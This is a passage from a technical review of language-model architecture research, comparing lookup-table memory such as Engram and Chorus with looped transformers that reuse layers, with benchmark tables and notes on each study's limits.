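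| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K, word problems | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, which is the gain its results table shows for a revised version of the test, MMLU-Redux.)

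Surprisingly, a lookup table helped more with reasoning puzzles than with trivia. Cheng and colleagues propose that with the table, the early layers no longer have to assemble phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. To test this, they measured how similar the two models' internal vectors were across layers. Layer 5 of the model with the table was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it. The early layers of the model with the table also came closer to its final prediction.

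However, the vectors for the layer comparison came from the last tokens of named entities, where a table of phrases should help most. The layers might match up quite differently on algebra. The similarity also doesn't show that the later layers used the freed depth for reasoning.

Tests on long documents give some indirect support. Cheng and colleagues stopped training the model with the table early so that both models had the same loss, and the table still raised the score for retrieving several planted items at once from 84.2 to 97.0 per cent. The score for following chains of variable assignments rose from 77.0 to 87.2 per cent. A table of two- and three-token phrases could not contain the answers to these tests. Some of the other gains may be partly noise, since the comparison involves one model of each kind and 3 points on HumanEval is five problems.

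### Tuning and the size of the network

Training settings can make a table look better than it is. Cheng and colleagues used the same settings for every split in their experiments on dividing parameters. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, tested how much this matters, using a related design called Chorus. Chorus looks up the last two tokens and the last three in one shared set of tables, then feeds the result to the network's input and to the attention parts of half its layers.

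Kocur trained dense networks of five sizes, with and without Chorus, on 1.34 billion tokens of Polish printed before 1918. For each Chorus model, he estimated how large a plain network would have to be to reach the same loss. He also tuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for the two kinds of model. This cut the table's benefit by 34 to 54 per cent, mainly because the plain networks had been further from their best rate. At 107 million parameters, the table lowered the loss by 0.063 at the original rate and by 0.029 after tuning.

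The table below gives the tuned results for lookup tables with about as many parameters as the network itself.

| Network size | Equivalent plain network | Network parameters replaced by each added parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.34 times as large | 0.31 |
| 47 million | 1.29 times | 0.27 |
| 107 million | 1.20 times | 0.19 |
| 204 million | 1.18 times | 0.17 |
| 349 million | 1.16 times | 0.14 |

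A parameter in the table therefore helped much less than one in the network, and it helped even less as the network grew. Larger tables helped more, but with quickly diminishing returns. A 47-million-parameter network with a table that brought the total to 1.07 billion still had a higher loss than a plain network of 107 million. But tables need little computation. With equal-sized tables, Chorus models trained 3 to 11 per cent faster than plain ones with the same loss.

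One possible reason for the decline is that larger networks are already good at assembling short phrases. But the larger networks were also trained much less for their size, with 3.8 tokens per parameter at 349 million parameters compared with 85 at 16 million. To separate the two effects, Kocur compared two networks with about the same number of tokens per parameter. The larger one still gained less, with 1.21 times at 107 million parameters compared with 1.34 times at 47 million.

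These networks are tiny by current standards, and the results come from one unusual body of text, mostly with one or two runs per setting. The small vocabulary of 8,000 tokens may also exaggerate the table's benefit, since it splits many words into pieces that the table can reassemble. At 47 million parameters, the gain fell by almost half when the vocabulary grew to 64,000, though at 349 million a vocabulary of 32,000 made little difference. The estimates may also be slightly low, because Kocur tuned only the network's learning rate. A lower rate for the table raised them slightly, but they still fell as the networks grew, from 1.36 times to 1.20.

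Yang, Zhou and colleagues at Baidu (2026) saw a similar decline in benefit when they reproduced Engram on dense networks in *FactorEngram*. Adding a 1-billion-parameter table to a 340-million-parameter network raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 48.1 to 49.1 per cent. Adding a 2-billion-parameter table to a 1-billion-parameter network raised it only from 55.6 to 55.8 per cent, and made prediction of Wikipedia text very slightly worse. The larger network had a smaller table relative to its size, and the team was testing Engram as a baseline for its own design, which gates the parts of each stored vector separately.

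Neither study repeats the comparison at 27 billion parameters, where the table replaced experts instead of being added to a dense network. A table may outperform the last few of 72 experts more easily than it outperforms extra width. But Kocur's results make it likely that separate tuning would change the size of Engram's advantage too.

Engram and Chorus can fetch only what the last few tokens identify. Memory layers avoid this limit by comparing the running vector with a large set of learned keys and reading the values whose keys match best. They resemble the key-value memory in feed-forward layers, except that only a few entries respond to each token. The whole context can affect which entries respond, so a program cannot fetch them ahead of time. Kocur cites a 2025 result by Berges and colleagues in which models with memory layers outperformed dense models that used more than twice the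 computation.

### Switching the table off

Researchers can switch off a separate table and leave everything else unchanged, which makes for a cleaner test than editing an ordinary network's weights. When Cheng and colleagues did this to their 27-billion-parameter model, it kept only 29 per cent of its score on TriviaQA, but 93 per cent on C3, a reading test that supplies the passage. The model kept up to 44 per cent of its score on other factual tests and at least 81 per cent on other reading tests.

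Cheng and colleagues caution that the network never ran without its table during training, so turning the table off may cause unrelated errors, especially on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore draw conclusions only from the two extremes, factual recall and reading. C3 is also multiple-choice, so even a damaged model gets some questions right by guessing.

Silencing the table is also a poor measure of how much it adds. Silencing lowered the model's TriviaQA score by about 36 points, yet the matched model without a table scored only 1.9 points lower than the intact model. The matched model's extra experts must therefore store most of the facts that depend on the table in Engram. Engram seems to have moved a large amount of lookup from the experts to the table and added only a little.

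Kocur's models show the same thing on a quiz of 688 factual questions. The 349-million-parameter network with a table got 24.0 per cent right, and 6.7 per cent when he set the table's phrase vectors to zero. A network trained without a table got 23.3 per cent. The table seemed to help clearly only at 107 million parameters, where the network with a table got 21.1 per cent and the one without got 16.1. Even there, the score depended heavily on which of several nearly equal learning rates he chose.

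An experiment with images shows that a model can depend on a lookup table without benefiting from it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, added Engram to a transformer that generates pictures as sequences of 256 tokens. They scored the results by FID, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. At equal total size, the plain model scored 2.02 and the one with a table scored 2.43. A third model, trained with a table of fixed random numbers, scored 2.53, almost as good as the model with the learned table.

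Yet the model with the learned table depended on it completely. Shutting the gate raised its FID from 4.89 to 115 on a smaller sample of images, and replacing the trained table with noise after training made its predictions much worse. A network can evidently rely on a table even when the table's learned contents bring very little benefit.

Random vectors can still be useful. If a short sequence of tokens always retrieves the same random vector, the trained layers around the table can learn what that vector signifies. The experiment shows that the table did not need training, but the network may still have used it to identify recent tokens. Wang and colleagues also tested only a dense model of moderate size, and image generation has no equivalent of trivia questions, which test recall of facts. A language model with a frozen random table would be a good test of how much of Engram's benefit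 comes from stored facts.

### Tables in released models

Some released models already use such tables. DeepSeek used Engram in a model released in September 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in its Engram tables, and uses 16 billion per token when generating text. The tables hold about 26 per cent of all the parameters, close to the best share in the much smaller experiments. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table with about 51 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also list LongCat-Flash-Lite and Google's Gemma 3n as models with lookup-based memory.

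In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of the DeepSeek and Qwen tables to zero and measured the damage.

| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, zeroed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.7% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| CMMLU, Chinese exam questions | 89.5% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

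Without its lookup table, DeepSeek's model lost about 70 per cent of its score on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known subjects. Its answers were still well formed but wrong. It kept 83 per cent of its score on TriviaQA, while the 27-billion-parameter model kept 29 per cent. A much larger network may also store well-known facts in its other weights and need the table mostly for obscure ones.

The gates fit this explanation. When the model reads "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one of its gates has a value of 0.035 on "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, Chen and colleagues found the phrase ending in "The" about half a million times and those ending in the tokens of "Pianoplayers" at most 15 times. When they compressed the table to roughly one bit per number, which made every stored vector less precise, accuracy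 fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of PopQA subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter.

This is good evidence that the tables act as lookup for rare facts. It doesn't show that the models store more knowledge than they would have without tables, because zeroing a table measures only how much the model depends on it. DeepSeek reports that the model matches an earlier one with three times as many parameters on knowledge and reasoning, but the two also differ in training data and several other parts of the design. It also reports that much larger models still do better on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, where storage should matter most.

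### A table that the network stopped using

In at least one case, training left the table almost unused. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Metis-1.6, a pair of models Vollmer built alone. The larger one, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters, and during pretraining it also had a table with another 1.77 billion. By the end of pretraining, the average gate was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every point where the table fed into Logos. Deleting the table from the finished model lowered its loss on a sample of text by 0.0006, a negligible improvement. Vollmer released both models without their tables.

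Vollmer suggests two reasons. First, the layers before the table were recurrent and already combined each token with the three before it, so the table had little to add. Second, each table had only about 1.7 million rows for 805 billion tokens of training text, so many phrases had to share a row. DeepSeek's tables have about 16 million rows each. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses its table alongside a recurrent layer, so recurrent layers alone do not make a table pointless.

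The gate may be a third reason. Engram's gate compares the running vector with the fetched content and can shut out a row that doesn't fit. The gate in Metis-1.6 depends only on the running vector and some fixed parameters, so it cannot distinguish a useful row from one that another phrase has corrupted. If most rows are noisy, the only remedy is to close the gate nearly everywhere.

A software error further complicates the result, because the training program never ran the optimiser Vollmer had chosen and trained the attention layers with a different method throughout. He also reports no version trained without the table, so the deletion shows that the finished models did not need it, but not that a better-built table would have failed. For the next Metis model, he plans a 50-billion-parameter table meant to hold rare facts.

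## Running the same layers several times

Experts and lookup tables give a network more storage while leaving the computation per token almost unchanged. A looped model instead adds computation without adding parameters. It runs each token's running vector through the same stack of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, before predicting the next token. Six layers run four times do as much computation as 24 separate layers, but the model stores the parameters of only six.

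Extra loops should help with skills that depend on a long chain of steps, for the same reason that depth helps a network track a changing state, but they should do little for skills that depend on stored content. Researchers can compare the looped model, which runs six layers four times, with two ordinary models. One runs the same six layers once, so it has equal parameters but does a quarter of the computation. The other has 24 layers, so it does equal computation but has four times as many parameters in its layers. Looped models usually outperform the ordinary model with equal parameters, so most of the disagreement is about the comparison at equal computation.

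### Storage and processing in Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, two models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters that run all their layers four times. The larger one scored 90.9 per cent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 62.3 per cent for Qwen3 8B. On the MMLU exam questions, it scored 74.6 per cent and Qwen3 8B scored 76.6. Ouro and Qwen3 were also trained on different data, so the team built small models to test what looping itself changes.

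To measure storage, they trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people. Each biography appeared 1,000 times, and they counted stored bits much as Allen-Zhu and Li had. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times, so looping did not increase how many facts they could store. But the larger models probably never reached their limit. If the lists of names and details were the same length as Allen-Zhu and Li's, 500,000 biographies contain roughly 24 million bits, which 12 million parameters could store at 2 bits each.

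The team measured processing with Mano, a task in chained arithmetic modulo 23. The model reads an expression with the operators first, such as + × 5 7 9, which means (5 × 7) + 9. Five times seven is 35, or 12 modulo 23, and adding 9 gives 21. The model must answer 21 immediately, without writing down the 12.

Mano requires very few facts, since a full table for one operation modulo 23 has only 529 entries. But an expression with ten operations contains 11 numbers, and there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose them, so a model cannot look up whole expressions. It has to work out the order of the operations and apply the same small tables repeatedly.

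The team trained models on expressions up to a maximum length and tested them on expressions of that maximum length. All the looped models below do as much computation as 12 separate layers. Guessing would score about 4 per cent.

| Layers and loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
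| 3 layers, once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping helped every time when the models had equal parameters. Two or three looped layers also beat 12 separate ones with equal computation, but six layers run twice did no better overall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that looping leaves the network less to learn, because it can use each step of the calculation it has learned on every pass, whereas an ordinary network has to learn the step again in each layer that needs it.

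*CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with Mamba, a recurrent design. On 24 operations, four layers run six times scored 99.35 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the same four layers run once and 37.45 per cent for 24 separate layers. Among models trained on ordinary text, however, the deeper ones without loops predicted it better for the same amount of computation.

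Looping also helped models combine facts to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" On three-step questions of this kind, Ouro-style models with more loops needed fewer training examples than the same six layers run once. This may be because a looped model can use the same layers for every step, so it does not need the second copy of each fact that the networks of Wang and colleagues had to store. Zhu and colleagues conjecture a similar explanation.

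The smaller Ouro model, which was trained with four loops, scored 41.2 per cent on MMLU after one loop, 67.5 per cent after four and 64.5 per cent after eight. The later loops cannot contain extra facts, because every loop uses the same parameters. Extra loops also raised scores on such tests much more in reasoning-heavy subjects than in knowledge-heavy ones.

### What a repeated block is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured what a model loses when repeated layers replace separate ones. In the main experiments, every model ran 20 layers for each token. The ordinary model had 20 separate layers. The looped models ran two layers once at the start and two once at the end. In between, they ran eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times. At a given width, all the models did nearly the same computation per token, but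 the looped ones had 61, 41 and 31 per cent of the ordinary model's parameters, respectively.

The researchers trained 116 models at six computing budgets and fitted one formula to all of them:

L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^α + B/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula with a different way of counting parameters. N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. If φ is 1, running a block four times lowers the loss as much as having four separate blocks would. If φ is 0, repeating the block doesn't lower the loss. The measured value of φ was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

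For example, an ordinary 20-layer model with 1 billion parameters has 50 million in each layer. The version with four loops has only eight distinct layers, four that run once and four that repeat, or about 410 million parameters including a small connecting layer. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, the four repeated layers are equivalent to about 7.6 separate ones. Adding the four that run once gives 11.6 layers, or about 580 million parameters. The looped model therefore performs like an ordinary 580-million-parameter model trained on the same text, but takes as much compute to train as the 1-billion-parameter model.

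At a fixed training budget, the ordinary models therefore had the lowest loss. Four loops raised the loss by roughly 0.1 bits per token, and the gap was about the same when the researchers trained one more pair of models with about 20 times their previous largest budget.

The effect of looping varied by skill. On questions that depend on stored knowledge, ordinary models were best at every budget, and looped models generally fell further behind as the number of loops increased. On questions about a supplied passage, models with two or four loops did about as well as ordinary ones. On mathematics word problems and simple reasoning tasks, such as following variable assignments, no model was consistently best. The differences on these tasks were no larger than those between repeat runs of the same model, so the claimed reasoning advantage of looping remains unresolved at this scale. Schwethelm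 and colleagues suggest that training on text with more reasoning might reveal a difference.

Fitting φ separately to each group of tests gave 0.58 for stored knowledge and 0.71 for reading. The 0.58 seems to conflict with the Ouro experiment, because if repeating layers adds no storage, φ for pure recall should be 0. But the knowledge tests measured the model's loss on answers to trivia and school science questions. That loss also depends on how well the model understands a question and finds the relevant fact, which loops could improve without storing anything new.

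φ also depends on the model's design and training. Truncated backpropagation, a common shortcut, calculates parameter adjustments from only the last few loops. It lowered the loss because the saved computation allowed training on more text, but φ fell to 0.38, so each repeat helped less. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel vectors from loop to loop instead of one, raised φ to 0.65. Two-loop models with hyperconnections matched or beat the ordinary models at some budgets, although the ordinary models had no equivalent improvement.

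The formula is also unlikely to hold for many loops, since it puts no limit on the benefit of repetition. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, fitted several formulas to models with up to eight loops and used them to predict the loss with 16. A formula that included a limit had less than a third of the error of one based on φ. More experts raised the limit, probably because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass.

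### Adding memory to a looped model

If looped models do worse on knowledge because they have fewer parameters, extra storage should help. Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, using 12-layer models of about 200 million parameters. Each layer could run up to three times, and the model learned when to stop. Some models also had memory banks of about 10 million parameters, with 1,024 learned entries for each layer and 512 that all layers shared. These banks are a small form of memory layer, an alternative to Engram's tables.

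The table compares these models with ordinary ones. The 36-layer models use as much computation as three loops but have many more parameters. The mathematics score measures how well a model predicts reference text, and lower is better.

| Model | Common-sense accuracy | Mathematics, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, looped | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 12 layers, looped, with memory | 51.1% | 1.616 |
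| 36 layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |
| 36 layers, wider | 53.5% | 1.761 |

In mathematics, the looped model beat even the 36-layer models. On common-sense questions, which depend more on stored knowledge, looping closed about half the gap between 12 and 36 layers, and adding memory improved the score by another point. Allowing up to seven loops instead of three improved mathematics scores only slightly and did not help with common sense.

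The memory result is fragile, however, because it comes from the best of three settings for how open the gates to the memory banks were when training began. With the other two, common-sense accuracy was 47.2 and 48.1 per cent, lower than without memory. The mathematics result is also limited, because it measures how well the model predicts reference text, not whether it can solve the problems.

Some looped models use memory as working space rather than as a store of facts. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, gave a model extra tokens as a scratchpad for Sudoku. With 8 tokens and a training penalty on extra loops, the model averaged 11.6 loops. With 32 tokens, it averaged 10.3 and still solved about 57 per cent of the puzzles. Extra working space can therefore replace some loops, but it does not supply missing facts.

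### Equal parameters or equal computation

A mixture of experts can restore the lost storage more thoroughly. *SMELT* (2026) describes a design that runs the middle half of its layers twice. In one example, a 12-layer model runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer runs in all. To offset the second pass's extra computation, the researchers narrowed the model's vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, then replaced the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. They also adjusted the attention heads so that the models with and without repeated layers needed about the same memory for earlier tokens.

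When parameters and computation were closely matched, the looped models had lower loss at every size tested and needed 6.8 to 18.0 per cent less training computation to reach a given loss, with the largest gains on code. At the largest size, 54 billion parameters, the looped model scored higher in all six groups of tests, including world knowledge. This suggests that the looped models' knowledge deficit in the earlier comparisons came from having fewer parameters rather than from looping. However, the matched models also differed in width and number of experts, so looping may not account for the whole gain.

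*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a looped mixture of experts, Loopie, with a larger ordinary one. Loopie has 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. The ordinary model has 30 billion, 3 billion of them active. Loopie was behind at first, but overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion training tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

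The researchers call this comparison compute-matched, but they matched the time per training step. Loopie has fewer distinct layers, so it uses less memory during training, which let the hardware process larger batches more efficiently. They estimate that it did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in the same time. Matching time makes sense for a developer paying for hardware, but it does not show that looping makes better use of each operation. The reported score also averages eight tests that mix knowledge with reasoning, so it does not show which of the two improved.

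Loopie uses only two loops because the benefit of each further loop fell quickly. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) reports that two-loop models nearly matched the best ordinary models at equal computation, with substantially fewer parameters.

*From Growing to Looping* (2026) makes both kinds of comparison. With the same number of parameters, looped models did better than ordinary ones on most kinds of task, especially those heavy in reasoning. When the ordinary model had as many separate layers as the looped model ran, counting repeats, the looped models usually did worse on knowledge, but some did better on simple reasoning tasks.

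| Comparison | Looped model's parameters | Looped model's computation | Result for the looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Mano, same layers | Equal | More | Better |
| Zhu and colleagues, Mano, 12 layers | Fewer | Equal | Better with two or three layers |
| *From Growing to Looping*, same layers | Equal | More | Better, especially on reasoning |
| *From Growing to Looping*, same depth | Fewer | Equal | Worse on knowledge, sometimes better on reasoning |
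| Schwethelm and colleagues | Fewer | Equal | Worse on knowledge, unclear on reasoning |
| Frey and colleagues, 36 layers | Fewer | Equal | Worse on common sense, better on mathematics |
| Gao and colleagues | Fewer | Equal time, more arithmetic | Better on average |
| *SMELT* | Equal | Equal | Better, including on knowledge |

Ouro's results against larger published models are hard to place in this table. As Gao and colleagues point out, a 2.6-billion-parameter model with four loops takes about as much computation to train on each token as an ordinary 10.4-billion-parameter model, so beating an 8-billion-parameter model does not show that looping saves computation.

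### Looping a model that has already been trained

All these models had loops from the start of training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added loops to models that were already trained, without changing any parameters, in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*. Repeating the middle layers usually made the models worse. In one test, six repeats lowered the average score on 16 tasks by 17.7 percentage points, to 37.9 per cent. A block of layers adds an update to the running vector, and the later layers were trained to work with the result of one update, so applying the full update several times pushes the vector too far.

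The researchers therefore divided the update into smaller steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (g(xₖ) − xₖ)/K

Here x is the running vector, g(x) is the block's output and K is the number of steps. With K = 3, the model adds a third of the update, recalculates the update from the new position and adds a third of that, then repeats the second step once. The total change stays close to that of a single pass. The main version of the method also blends the result with the block's original output.

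Across 45 combinations of model and test, 27 scores rose by more than 0.3 percentage points, 12 barely changed and 6 fell. The largest gains were on multiple-choice tests that the researchers describe as knowledge-heavy. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 57.1 to 59.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 33.7 to 35.7 per cent on GPQA, a gain of nine questions out of 448. When the researchers fixed the settings in advance for a larger Qwen3 model, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

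A gain on knowledge questions is compatible with the finding that loops mainly help with processing, because the parameters did not change and the models could not have gained new facts. Smaller steps may have helped them use facts they had stored but failed to recall, like those Calderon and Yona identified. The tests also require more than recall, and Zhu and colleagues count MMLU-Pro among the reasoning-heavy ones. The looped versions had equal parameters but did more computation per token, so the results do not show whether a larger model would have used that computation better.
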